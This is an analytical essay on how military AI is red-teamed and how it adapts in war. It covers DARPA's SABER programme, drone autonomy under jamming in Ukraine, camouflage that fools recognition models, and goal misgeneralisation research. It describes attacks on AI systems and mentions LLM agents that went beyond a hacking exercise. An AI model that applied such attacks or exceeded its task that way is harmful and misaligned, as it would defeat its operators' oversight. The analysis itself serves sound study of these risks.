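In March 2025 Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, told prospective contractors that operational red-teaming of military AI did not exist (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). He manages SABER, a DARPA programme that aims to build a red team for military AI, meaning a group with permission to imitate an adversary in order to find weaknesses. If he is right, the Pentagon had for more than 12 years required confidence that weapons would work against adaptive adversaries without a way to test for attacks on the weapons' AI, although it had established ways to test for ordinary cyber attacks.

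DARPA's *SABER* contrasts the extensive work on natural distribution shift with the much weaker evidence about inputs that an adversary controls. Researchers have known since 2014 that such inputs can manipulate AI systems, but they have mostly demonstrated this under idealized conditions. The operational security risks of AI on the battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown".

The risks are unknown and may be smaller than laboratory results suggest. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers in the laboratory usually have complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. An enemy would have less of both. However, most experiments test one type of attack at a time, while an enemy can combine several.

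SABER's red team combines physical objects such as decoys and camouflage, attacks on the AI model itself, cyber attacks, and electronic warfare. The combination matters because a defence against one can make a system more vulnerable to another. For example, engineers add AI to drones partly so that the drones can finish a mission after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. But without that link, nobody can correct a drone whose sensors are also receiving misleading data. Testing the drone separately against jamming and against false data would miss this problem.

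The programme plans two series of exercises with existing systems.

| | Autonomous ground vehicle | Small helicopter-type drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cross difficult terrain to reach a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| What its developers want | A high average speed | A high share of successful missions |
| What the red team wants | A low average speed | A high share of failed missions |
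| Main sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, lidar and radar | Cameras, possibly with thermal imaging |

Each series lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the red team then has to improve its score by 10%, 20% and finally 40%. The score is

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, both rescaled, and the three weights θ add up to one.

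This score can rank a less harmful attack above a more harmful one if it takes less time and money. In an invented example, a vehicle normally averages 10 metres per second. One attack slows it to 4, but takes a lot of time and money (T = C = 0.8). Another slows it only to 7, but is quick and cheap (T = C = 0.2). With equal weights, the first attack scores 1.5 and the second 2.7. This ranking makes sense if the enemy has little time or money. A commander who faces a rich and patient enemy should look at P alone, because the red team could reach its 40% target with cheaper attacks that are no more harmful.

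For the drone, Bastian's slides list the rate of failed missions as the red team's measure, but using that rate for P in the formula would lower the team's score whenever its attacks improved. P presumably has to be the success rate under attack divided by the normal success rate.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the SABER exercises will also compare how attacks fare with different levels of access to the system. These range from "white-box", in which attackers can see the system's internals, to "hidden-box". Keeping the software secret is a good defence if attacks work only with white-box access, but it won't help much if they also work without it.

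SABER's red team can learn from one experiment to the next, so it represents an enemy better than novelties introduced on a schedule do. The developers will get feedback, but there will be no back-and-forth with them during the exercises, and making their systems more robust is outside the programme's scope. SABER therefore resembles the first round against KataGo, in which only the attacker was improving. A successful attack would prove that a weakness exists, but if an attack fails, there may still be a weakness that the red team would need more than nine months to exploit.

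The programme also excludes generative AI. It tests small models that do jobs such as recognising objects, and it assumes that the vehicles work alone, not in swarms. Its results will be of little use for judging the LLM agents that attack and defend networks.

Outsiders may not see those results, because participants in the exercises need a SECRET clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. Proposals were due on 6 May 2025 and the programme lasts 24 months, so it can't finish before May 2027. For now, the lack of published failures is not evidence that the vehicle and the drone performed well.

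### Learned agents in a real fighter

The best-known trial of learned agents in a real aircraft used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software could fly it. The agents came from a DARPA programme on air combat. In August 2020, one of the programme's agents, from a small US company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The agent had two advantages that it could not count on in flight. The simulator gave it perfect information about its opponent's position, and it often attacked head-on with its gun, which training rules forbid in real aircraft because of the risk of collision.

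AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Over 21 flights up to September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That September the jet flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but did not need to during the dogfights. When DARPA announced the tests in April 2024, it did not disclose who won.

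These flights are good evidence that agents trained in simulation can control a real fighter close to another aircraft. But people kept changing the software between flights, so this is not an example of zero-shot transfer, and the 21 flights should not be treated as 21 trials of one agent. The calculation for repeated trials doesn't apply because a version that flew well in the spring might behave differently after the summer's changes.

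The human pilot was a more demanding opponent than the scripted missiles in Scenario Zero because he could respond to what the X-62A did. But he had only a few flights to learn how it behaved, and both sides had to follow safety rules. A pilot who wants everyone to land safely won't look for weaknesses as single-mindedly as Gleave and colleagues' attackers did, and some weaknesses may only appear in manoeuvres he isn't allowed to try.

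Safety pilots also make the results harder to interpret. Suppose they take over three times in another series of 20 flights and nothing else goes wrong. Without them, the agent might have recovered all three times or crashed all three times, so its failure rate could be anything from 0% to 15%. Testers can narrow this range by replaying the three situations in a simulator, but that means relying on the simulator again.

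### Avoiding emitters at sea and in the air

Flying around a threat is simpler than a dogfight and closer to what many military drones will have to do. In a 2026 flight by the US defence companies L3Harris and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021, drones detected radio emitters and changed their routes to avoid them. The flight required sensing and replanning on real aircraft, where signals can be weak or arrive from misleading directions. An agent doesn't face that problem in a simulator that gives it an emitter's exact position.

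Such a flight is evidence about how the drones handle an opponent only if the emitters' operators can respond to them. If the emitters stay on and in the same place, the drones face only an unfamiliar map. An enemy can switch off its radar, move it, or use decoy emitters to push the drones towards a place it chooses. It could then exploit a rule that always steers away from signals as easily as the rule of changing corridor after every loss. A convincing test would let the operators watch several flights and change their tactics before the next one.

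Trials can also fail without an enemy. During a US Navy test off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and jumped over its deck, according to a Reuters investigation that August. Reuters' source blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. L3Harris, which supplied one of the autonomy programs, said it stood by the safety and capability of its product.

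The Wall Street Journal later described a Navy test from May 2025 in which more than a dozen boats using software from Anduril, another US defence company, rejected their instructions and stopped in the water as a safety measure. But the stationary boats became a hazard to other vessels. Anduril replied that such problems are a normal part of developing weapons.

That defence is fair, because a test series without failures is probably too easy and it is much better to find a fault off California than in a war. But the defence is reassuring only if the company fixes the fault and the boats then pass the same test.

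Reuters' account points to the connections between programs, and the boats in the May test stopped because of how their software handled instructions, so neither incident is good evidence that learned policies transfer badly. A simulation of the navigation policy alone would have missed both problems because it would not have included the radio links, the boats' engines or the crews who set everything up. The clearest advantage of a field trial is that it tests parts of the system that nobody thought to model.

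The stalled boats also show how a safe response in one setting can be dangerous in another. Stopping is sensible for a single boat in open water, but not for a boat in the path of others. It could be worse in a contested environment, because a stationary boat is easy to hit. An enemy who found a way to cause the same fault could stop a whole fleet without fooling any boat's navigation.

Few test ranges can reproduce that kind of pressure. Heavy jamming can disrupt civilian aircraft and phones, so testers have to limit where and when they use it. They also can't let a red team destroy an expensive prototype every time it finds a weakness. Simulation is still the only practical way to run millions of encounters with a trained opponent. A field trial can then check whether the worst attacks found in simulation also work on the real machine.

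## Autonomous drones under jamming in war

Test ranges have to limit jamming, but drone crews in Ukraine have worked under it for years. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, estimated that Russia had about one major electronic-warfare system for every 10 km of front. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"*, RUSI also estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month.

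A remotely piloted drone usually relies on two radio signals. The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the camera picture back, and satellite navigation such as GPS gives the drone its position. Jamming can block both. Spoofing imitates the satellite signals, so the drone calculates a false position and flies off course. An onboard camera and small computer can work without either signal, keeping a chosen target in view or comparing the ground below with stored images to work out where the drone is.

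*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is the most detailed public account of how this works in practice. It draws on interviews by CSIS, a Washington think tank, with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and US manufacturers. The report describes Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 m. A drone that locks on to its target from 1 km away can begin its final approach before it reaches the jamming. At 100 km/h, it needs about 11 seconds to cover the last 300 m. A truck driving at 60 km/h moves about 180 m in that time, so a drone that flew straight on would miss.

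Some remedies involve no AI. One widely used Ukrainian system has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Since 2024 both sides have also flown drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, so there is no radio link to jam.

### Four jobs for onboard software

"Autonomy" covers several jobs, some of which require much more generalisation than others. The last column of the table describes the use of autonomy for each job in Ukraine up to the end of 2024, according to CSIS.

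| Job | What the software does | What it has to cope with | Use in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Works out the drone's position from its camera and stored maps | New terrain, weather, seasons and light | Long-range drones and some reconnaissance drones |
| Terminal guidance | Follows a target that the pilot has picked and steers into it | Changes of angle, distance and speed over a few seconds | In serial production |
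| Target selection | Finds and classifies possible targets | New vehicles, camouflage, decoys and civilians | Basic recognition, with people deciding whether to attack |
| Coordination | Divides the work among several drones | Lost drones, broken links and the enemy's reactions | Small experiments |

Terminal guidance requires the least transfer from training because the pilot has already solved the hardest problem, identifying the target. The simplest software only follows the part of the picture that the pilot marked, so it doesn't need to recognize a truck. A drone can therefore hit its target in a heavily contested environment while using very little of what it learned in training.

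Navigation is harder, but the difficulties are mostly ordinary distribution shift, since enemies rarely alter the ground to mislead a drone. Drones from the US company Skydio, for example, could at first navigate by camera only below 30 m, because the view from higher up had too few distinct features. Better software and more data raised the limit to 300 m.

In target selection, the enemy controls what the targets look like, so an agent has to cope with deliberate changes as well as ordinary ones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* makes a similar distinction, noting that machine learning is easier to add to drones for predictable, specific tasks such as terminal guidance and navigation without GPS.

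With small attack drones, the pilot flies most of the way and software handles the end. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone, by contrast, flies much of its route on its own, and a person usually controls the final approach. CSIS says the Lyutyi may account for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian refineries. One operator described receiving a plan of 15 to 20 pages before a mission, with the timing worked out to the minute. Analysts do much of the adapting to Russian air defences before the drone takes off.

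### What the hit rates measure

CSIS reports an estimate that autonomous navigation raises the share of strikes that succeed from 10–20% to 70–80%. In interviews, people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with these numbers. Their agreement makes the estimate more credible, but it still comes from people who use or make the equipment, and manufacturers have a reason to favour a high estimate.

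How much guidance improves a drone's chance of success depends heavily on the success rate without it. CSIS also reports that most missions with small, cheap attack drones succeed 10% to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30% to 50%. An unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same 30–50% range for manually controlled drones in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. CSIS's summary that guidance makes success "three to four times more likely" fits a starting rate of 20%. The improvement would be seven- or eightfold from a starting rate of 10%, but only 1.4 to 2.7 times for a skilled pilot. Guidance may therefore help mainly by making average pilots nearly as good as the best ones.

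The low starting rate has some support from the Russian side. A Russian unit told the newspaper Izvestia that 90% of Ukraine's small attack drones near Bakhmut failed to reach their targets, according to The EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks*. But both sides had a reason to give a low success rate, since the Russian unit was praising its own jammers and Ukrainian companies were selling products to counter them.

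It also matters when the count begins:

P(hit) = P(drone gets close enough to lock on) × P(hit after locking on)

Counting guided drones from lock-on but manual ones from launch would make guidance look far more effective than it is. If, for example, 40% of guided drones got close enough to lock on and 75% of those hit, only 30% of launches would succeed. The comparison also depends on what counts as a hit. CSIS explains that guided drones usually strike within a "reasonable radius", so they might hit a tank but miss the part that would destroy it.

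Guided drones were also rare when CSIS collected these estimates. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, when it contracted for nearly two million drones of all kinds. Commanders therefore probably gave them to good units and used them on targets that justified the expense. A fair comparison would require the same crews to fly both types against randomly assigned targets, but an army at war is unlikely to run such a test.

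Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine wanted guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, and suggested that this could mean a twelvefold increase in killing power. Guidance alone could not do that. If half the drones became four times as likely to hit and the rest stayed the same, the average hit rate would rise by a factor of

(0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 1) = 2.5

To reach twelvefold, Ukraine would also have to fly almost five times as many drones.

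Wartime reports are also vague about autonomy. CSIS found that Ukraine has no legal definition of the term and that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" to mean "unmanned". In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces used dozens of ground robots and drones in what CSIS calls their first fully unmanned operation, but people steered all of them by remote control. The makers of two guidance systems told CSIS their products can hit targets moving at 64 and 80 km/h, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says Ukraine's AI drones "can't hit moving trucks yet". Both claims could be true of different drones, and each side chooses which videos to release.

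### Shield AI's claim and the war with Iran

Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, told Taylor (2026), in *Shield AI president*, that "the vast majority, if not 99%" of military systems fail when an enemy jams GPS and communications. He gave no data and was promoting his company's AI pilots as the solution.

Independent evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. The GMLRS is a rocket that steers by satellite and inertial navigation. Ukrainian military data obtained by RUSI show that its share of successful hits fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to around 30% in 2023–24, and often to about 8% in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. On average, the share roughly halved each year. Jamming played a significant part, but Russia also got better at shooting missiles and rockets down, so the figures don't isolate the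 effect of jamming.

Tseng's suggestion to ask his competitors about their last ten missions in Ukraine or Iran is a good test, though even ten successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. There is less public evidence than that for his own company, Shield AI. CSIS describes a 2024 demonstration in which the company's V-BAT drone got past seven jammers on a test range. It then flew 95 km into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery, which a rocket strike later hit. This was impressive, but it was a single mission, and company engineers supported it in the field.

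Tseng also argued that Ukraine and Iran present essentially the same electronic-warfare environment. If so, a drone that worked in one should work in the other with little change. The best public evidence on this is the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026), which reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones and specialists went to the Persian Gulf to help protect US bases after Iranian drones had got through American defences. The article gives no hit rates for the interceptors there, and because specialists came with them, any success would not show that the software had transferred on its own.

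### One summer of the Hornet

The Hornet, a drone from the US company Perennial Autonomy, is the clearest example with known dates of an advantage and the responses to it. It costs about €4,000, recognises targets from the air and can navigate by camera. An analyst at the defence publisher Janes said the Hornet's developers had trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, according to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026).

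In May 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced "Logistics Lockdown", a programme of strikes on Russian supply routes that relied mainly on the Hornet. *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), from the Lithuanian news site Lrytas, reports that Tochnyi, an open-source analysis group, identified 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles that month. Drones other than the Hornet may have carried out some of them.

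| Date | Move | Who adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Russia jams drones along the front | Russian jamming units |
| 2024 | Ukraine begins buying drones with onboard guidance | Ukrainian engineers |
| May 2026 | Ukraine expands its strikes on supply trucks | Engineers and commanders |
| Around 1 June 2026 | Striped Russian trucks appear in photographs | Russian soldiers |
| By October 2026 | Russian interceptor drones are hunting Hornets | Russian drone units |

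The stripes painted on trucks are meant to confuse drone software. They imitate "dazzle" camouflage from the First World War, which made it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and direction. Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas, says in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", because they no longer resemble the images in the training data. He expects any particular pattern to have "a brief shelf life", since engineers can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles.

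Stripes that soldiers choose by guesswork are unfamiliar to the agent but not tailored to it, like the limp and random blockers that Gleave and colleagues tried. If Russia recovered a working copy of the Hornet's software, it could search for a tailored pattern. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms encrypt their onboard software to make it harder to copy, and encryption would also hinder such a search.

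It is unclear how well the stripes worked. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) says their effect depends on the quality of a drone's sensors and algorithms, and on whether it also has a thermal camera. Paint that changes only a truck's colours would do little to hide a warm engine. A Ukrainian officer told UNITED24 Media (2026) that the stripes would not stop his side from burning the trucks, but he had an incentive to say so.

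It is also unclear how autonomous the Hornet is. The Janes analyst described launching hundreds of the drones towards a rough area and letting AI direct them to targets they find, but Lrytas reports that people still choose the targets. If a person checks the picture, the paint has to fool that person as well as the software, and people can recognise a truck with zebra stripes fairly easily.

Shooting a Hornet down avoids this problem. The Ukrainian defence site Militarnyi illustrated *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) with a still from a Russian video showing a Hornet in the sights of an interceptor drone. *РФ навчилася протидіяти дронам Hornet*, from the news agency УНІАН, reports that a Ukrainian officer said in October that Russia had to some extent learned to counter Hornets. He warned against fixating on one wonder weapon in a war where trends change every few months. The advantage had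 clearly shrunk in about five months, but it had not disappeared. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, still considered medium-range strike drones effective in September.

### Ten days with a slower satellite link

Many Hornets carried a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which extended their range and is hard to jam. In October 2026 that link became unreliable for reasons unrelated to Russian jamming.

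A Ukrainian defence-ministry source said that on the night of 14 October SpaceX stopped terminals on its military service from working above 160 km/h. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine the reason* (2026) reports that the source told the news agency Ukrinform that units had lost connections at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h. Hornets cruise at 100 to 120 km/h, within that range. Service returned to normal on 24 October, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). Who ordered the restriction is disputed.

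Ukrainian units cancelled missions when they lost the link, and one reportedly flew none for three days, according to Centrum.cz's *Rusové dostali volno díky americkému vypínači* (2026), a Czech summary of agency reports. This suggests that the units did not rely much on autonomy, since losing the link should have made little difference if their drones could have finished missions alone and commanders had trusted them to.

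The gaps in connection could be short. 24 Канал's *Starlink обмежив швидкість Силам оборони України* (2026) reports that one corps saw connections drop for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 km/h. A drone flies about 300 to 670 m in that time, a distance terminal guidance can handle. But if the drone loses contact while its pilot is still looking for a target, the guidance has nothing to lock on to.

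The episode shows that as late as October 2026, after a summer of strikes with AI-guided drones, many missions could not go ahead without a reliable connection to a person. It does not prove that the software would have failed. Commanders may have cancelled flights because they wanted a person to approve each strike, or because a pilot had to steer the drone to the right area first. Fast interceptor drones, which depend heavily on the link, probably accounted for some of the cancellations.

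### Who did the adapting

A rival view is that Ukraine's drones have kept up with Russian countermeasures because people update them quickly and build them in huge numbers, and that an agent's own ability to generalise matters much less. Most of the evidence so far fits this view. In the Hornet's case, people painted the trucks and flew the interceptors, and people would also have to retrain the software.

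Ukrainian companies organise their work around quick updates. According to CSIS, they train small models on small datasets and can retrain them whenever Russia introduces new decoys or camouflage. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* adds that the government created one shared military dataset with standard labels. Hardware can take longer to fix. Skydio's older X2 drone used fixed radio frequencies because the US military requirements behind it dated from the early 2010s and assumed little jamming. It struggled in Ukraine in 2022, and Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits there over the next two years while developing a replacement that could resist jamming.

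Russia's glide bombs became more accurate without any learning software. Journalists at the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua used satellite images to measure how often the bombs hit the tree lines where Ukrainian troops shelter. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* (2026) reports that the bombs hit tree lines 1.3 times as often as random bombing would in one area in 2025, and about two to three and a half times as often in another area in 2026. The journalists largely credit new antennas that can separate satellite signals from jamming. The comparison is not a controlled test, since the second area may have had better-mapped targets. But it is one of the few wartime measurements that outsiders can repeat, because the craters are visible from space.

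Interceptor drones are limited by their speed, which no amount of generalisation would overcome. In April 2024 Ukraine's defence-technology agency, Brave1, asked companies for drones that could catch targets flying at up to 150 km/h, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026). The Kyiv Independent reports that the new interceptors helped raise interception rates for Russia's propeller-driven Shahed drones to a peak of around 95%. Russia then switched to jet-powered versions that fly at roughly 450 km/h. It launched about 350 of them in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to Texty figures in Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026).

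Ukraine shot down nearly 60% of Russian jet drones on average over the three months to October, its General Staff said in UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. The share getting through had risen from about 5% to about 40%. Even with perfect software, an interceptor can't catch a target that flies much faster than it does. Ukraine needed faster interceptors, and fighter jets partly made up for the lack of them. By late October, some units reported interception rates of around 80%, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026). These figures are Ukrainian claims and cover the whole air defence. Even estimates of how many long-range drones Russia launched in May vary, from nearly 7,500 to 8,100.

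The argument about numbers is weaker. If each drone has an independent 15% chance of hitting, an army needs 15 of them for a 90% chance of at least one hit. If guidance raises each drone's chance to 75%, it needs only two. Guidance is also cheap. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for $50 to $100. If we assume for illustration that an ordinary drone costs $500, a $100 module pays for itself once it raises the hit rate from 15% to 18%.

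Sending more drones also helps least against jamming, because the drones' failures are not independent. If a jammer protects a target half the time and stops every unguided drone while it is on, sending more of them cannot raise the chance of a hit above 50%. Terminal guidance helps when the jammer is on, while an engineer's next update would come too late for a drone already inside the jamming.

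Engineers need anything from days to years to respond to a new antenna, paint scheme or engine, whereas a drone's onboard autonomy has a few seconds to respond when a truck turns. There is good evidence from Ukraine that drones can make these quick adjustments, but very little that an agent can do the engineers' part by itself. If thousands of guided drones run the same model, a camouflage pattern that fools one will probably fool the rest until engineers retrain the model.

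## Why changing environments raise the stakes

A changing environment makes an agent fail more often and can make each failure more serious. No one can test an agent in conditions that don't exist yet. Agents also tend to lose contact with people when conditions are least familiar. An enemy who finds a failure can trigger it again, and agents running the same policy fail together.

### How change adds to the danger

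Someone testing a drone's target recognition in 2025 had no reason to include trucks with zebra stripes, because Russian soldiers had not yet started painting them. Suppose tests show that an agent fails in 1% of missions. A year later, one mission in ten takes place in conditions that nobody tested, and the agent fails in half of those. Its overall failure rate is now

(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 5.9%

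More tests in the old conditions would measure the 1% more precisely, but they would not measure the other two numbers. Using the agent also creates some of the new conditions. An enemy has no reason to paint stripes on its trucks to confuse drones until drones are hunting them, so even a perfect series of tests before deployment would not include striped trucks.

Jamming makes a mission harder and also cuts the link to the person who might correct a mistake, so supervision protects much less than its average availability suggests. In another invented example, an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of ordinary missions and 20% of jammed ones. A supervisor corrects nine mistakes in ten when the link works and none when it doesn't. If the enemy jams one mission in ten, about 2.1% of all missions end in an uncorrected mistake. If the same number of links failed at random across all missions,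 the figure would be about 0.55%.

Chance doesn't repeat a failure on purpose, but an enemy does. Once he knows how to trigger a flaw, the number of missions he can spoil before engineers repair it is roughly

missions per day × share in which he can trigger the flaw × days until the repair

At 20 missions a day, an adversary whose trigger works half the time spoils 140 missions if the repair takes two weeks, and 30 if it takes three days. How rarely the flaw appeared in testing doesn't change these totals and affects only how long the adversary needs to find it.

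A comparison of two fleets of 100 drones shows the danger from copies. In one, each drone has an independent 2% chance of failing on a mission. In the other, all the drones share one flaw, and something triggers it on 2% of missions.

| Result of one mission | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones lost | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of losing none | 13% | 98% |
| Chance of losing ten or more | About 1 in 30,000 | 2% |
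| Chance of losing all 100 | Practically zero | 2% |

Most real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. If n drones each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two failures is ρ, the variance in the number lost is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 1.4 drones when ρ is 0 and 14 when ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 4.6.

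The fleet with the shared flaw can also look safer in trials. Over 30 missions, it has a 55% chance of losing no drones, while the other fleet would lose about 60. A commander who compared those two records would probably choose the fleet with the shared flaw, even though it could lose every drone at once.

Armies can reduce this risk by using several models. Suppose ten models each control ten drones, and each model independently has a 2% chance of a flaw that would lose its drones. The chance of losing the whole fleet is then negligible, but the chance of losing at least ten drones rises to 18%. The army must also test and update ten models. The flaws may not be independent, since the cyclic attack on KataGo sometimes beat other Go programs as well.

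The 2% in all these calculations applies only if the flaw is triggered by chance. An enemy who can trigger it can wait until all 100 drones are in the air.

### Skill that transfers to the wrong goal

So far, "failure" has meant that the agent can't do its job. An agent can also fail by remaining skilful in a new environment but pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a simple video game called CoinRun.

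The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the software kept generating new levels but always put the coin at the right end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach, without training the agent any further.

The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right end of the level, generally ignoring the coin on the way. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so nothing there favoured the goal the researchers intended. Further tests suggested that the agent had learned to go right rather than to look for the wall.

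The agent had learned to handle obstacles from the varied levels, but had learned nothing about coins. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. For an army, this means that the number of training environments matters less than whether they separate the real goal from everything that usually accompanies it.

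Langosco and colleagues found other versions of the problem. One agent learned to navigate mazes to a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. In training, the agent would have earned the same reward whether it was seeking the colour or the shape, and the same ambiguity could arise when training a drone to recognise vehicles. In another game, agents earned points only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

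Ordinary scores can hide a wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a baseline agent, which often had the coin on its path anyway. The researchers could tell what the trained agent had learned only by watching it run straight past coins. They also tested a method called ACE, which kept learning from the new levels without any reward, and that agent went back for the coin. This is encouraging, but ACE requires experience of the new environment, which an agent on its first mission may not have.

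These are small agents in simple games, and the evidence from the LLM agents of 2026 is less clear. The agents that went beyond AISI's hacking exercise in July were skilful at something nobody had asked them to do, but faulty instructions may explain part of their behaviour.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why better transfer can make goal misgeneralisation worse. Some agents plan by predicting the outcome of each action and scoring it. If the scoring is wrong, better predictions let the agent pursue the wrong outcome more competently. Langosco and colleagues add that a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results, not just the accidents to which an incompetent agent is limited.

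To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose an agent has the right goal in 95% of unfamiliar situations, whether or not its skill transfers.

| Result in an unfamiliar situation | Skill transfers 20% of the time | Skill transfers 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Skilful, with the right goal | 19% | 85.5% |
| Skilful, with the wrong goal | 1% | 4.5% |
| Not skilful | 80% | 10% |

Better transfer makes both useful missions and skilful harm 4.5 times as common. Count a useful mission as +1, an unskilful one as 0 and a skilful mission towards the wrong goal as −H. If g is the chance that the goal is right, better transfer does more harm than good when

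H > g / (1 − g)

With g at 95%, the threshold is 19. A drone might train to attack supply convoys in a simulator where the most valuable truck always drives in front, and learn to attack the leading vehicle instead. If an ambulance then leads a real convoy, a clumsy drone would probably miss it, but a more capable one would get past the jamming and hit it. That could easily be more than 19 times as bad as a successful mission is good.

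Unskilful missions can also hurt people, for example when a drone crashes into a house, and counting that harm would raise the threshold. Developers can also raise it by improving g. If g were 99.9%, a skilful mistake would have to be 999 times as bad. The danger comes from improving skill faster than the reliability of the goal, and skill is usually much easier to measure.

### Harm from failure and harm from success

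An agent that fails in war can hit the wrong target. *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) quotes a source close to the AI company Anthropic who said that current systems behave unpredictably in novel scenarios. In a weapon, the source said, this could cause "friendly fire, mission failure or unintended escalation".

Escalation is the hardest of these to contain, because it depends on how the other side interprets the failure. If an armed drone crosses a border, the government there has to decide whether it was an attack, a fault or the work of a hacker. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns that the complexity of military AI makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from system failure. Even the drone's owner may not know the cause at first.

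Speed makes this worse. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) argues that AI can accelerate a crisis, amplify errors and leave fewer chances to de-escalate. He calls for mandatory human checks on lethal actions and independent reviews of every AI-related failure. But a human check helps only if the person has time to notice what the machine missed, and fast systems take that time away.

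The Atlantic Council also asked workshop participants how NATO should respond to an imagined attack by swarms of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. The participants preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to missiles and cyber attacks. Jamming seems the most cautious military response because it kills nobody directly, but it may also cut off the only people who could call the drones back. That would remove one way of ending the attack if the drones can carry on without a link.

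An agent that works well creates different dangers, because after many good recommendations people give it more responsibility and check it less carefully. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) describes the concern that operators may approve a computer's recommendations automatically, without exercising real control.

Total harm can increase even as an agent improves, because commanders may use a better agent more often. If it makes half as many mistakes per mission but they use it on three times as many missions, the number of mistakes rises by 50%. The extra missions may justify the additional mistakes, but the lower error rate alone is not enough to establish that.

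Reliable agents could also make leaders readier to use force, since a government that sends machines instead of soldiers doesn't have to justify its own soldiers' deaths. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots warn in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) that widespread use of autonomous weapons could weaken long-standing legal restraints that protect civilians.

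At the extreme, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described swarms of "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" controlled by powerful AI. According to Common Dreams' *Hegseth Demands Anthropic Let Military Use AI However It Wants*, he wrote that such a force could defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen. No such swarm exists, but making the drones more reliable would increase this danger.

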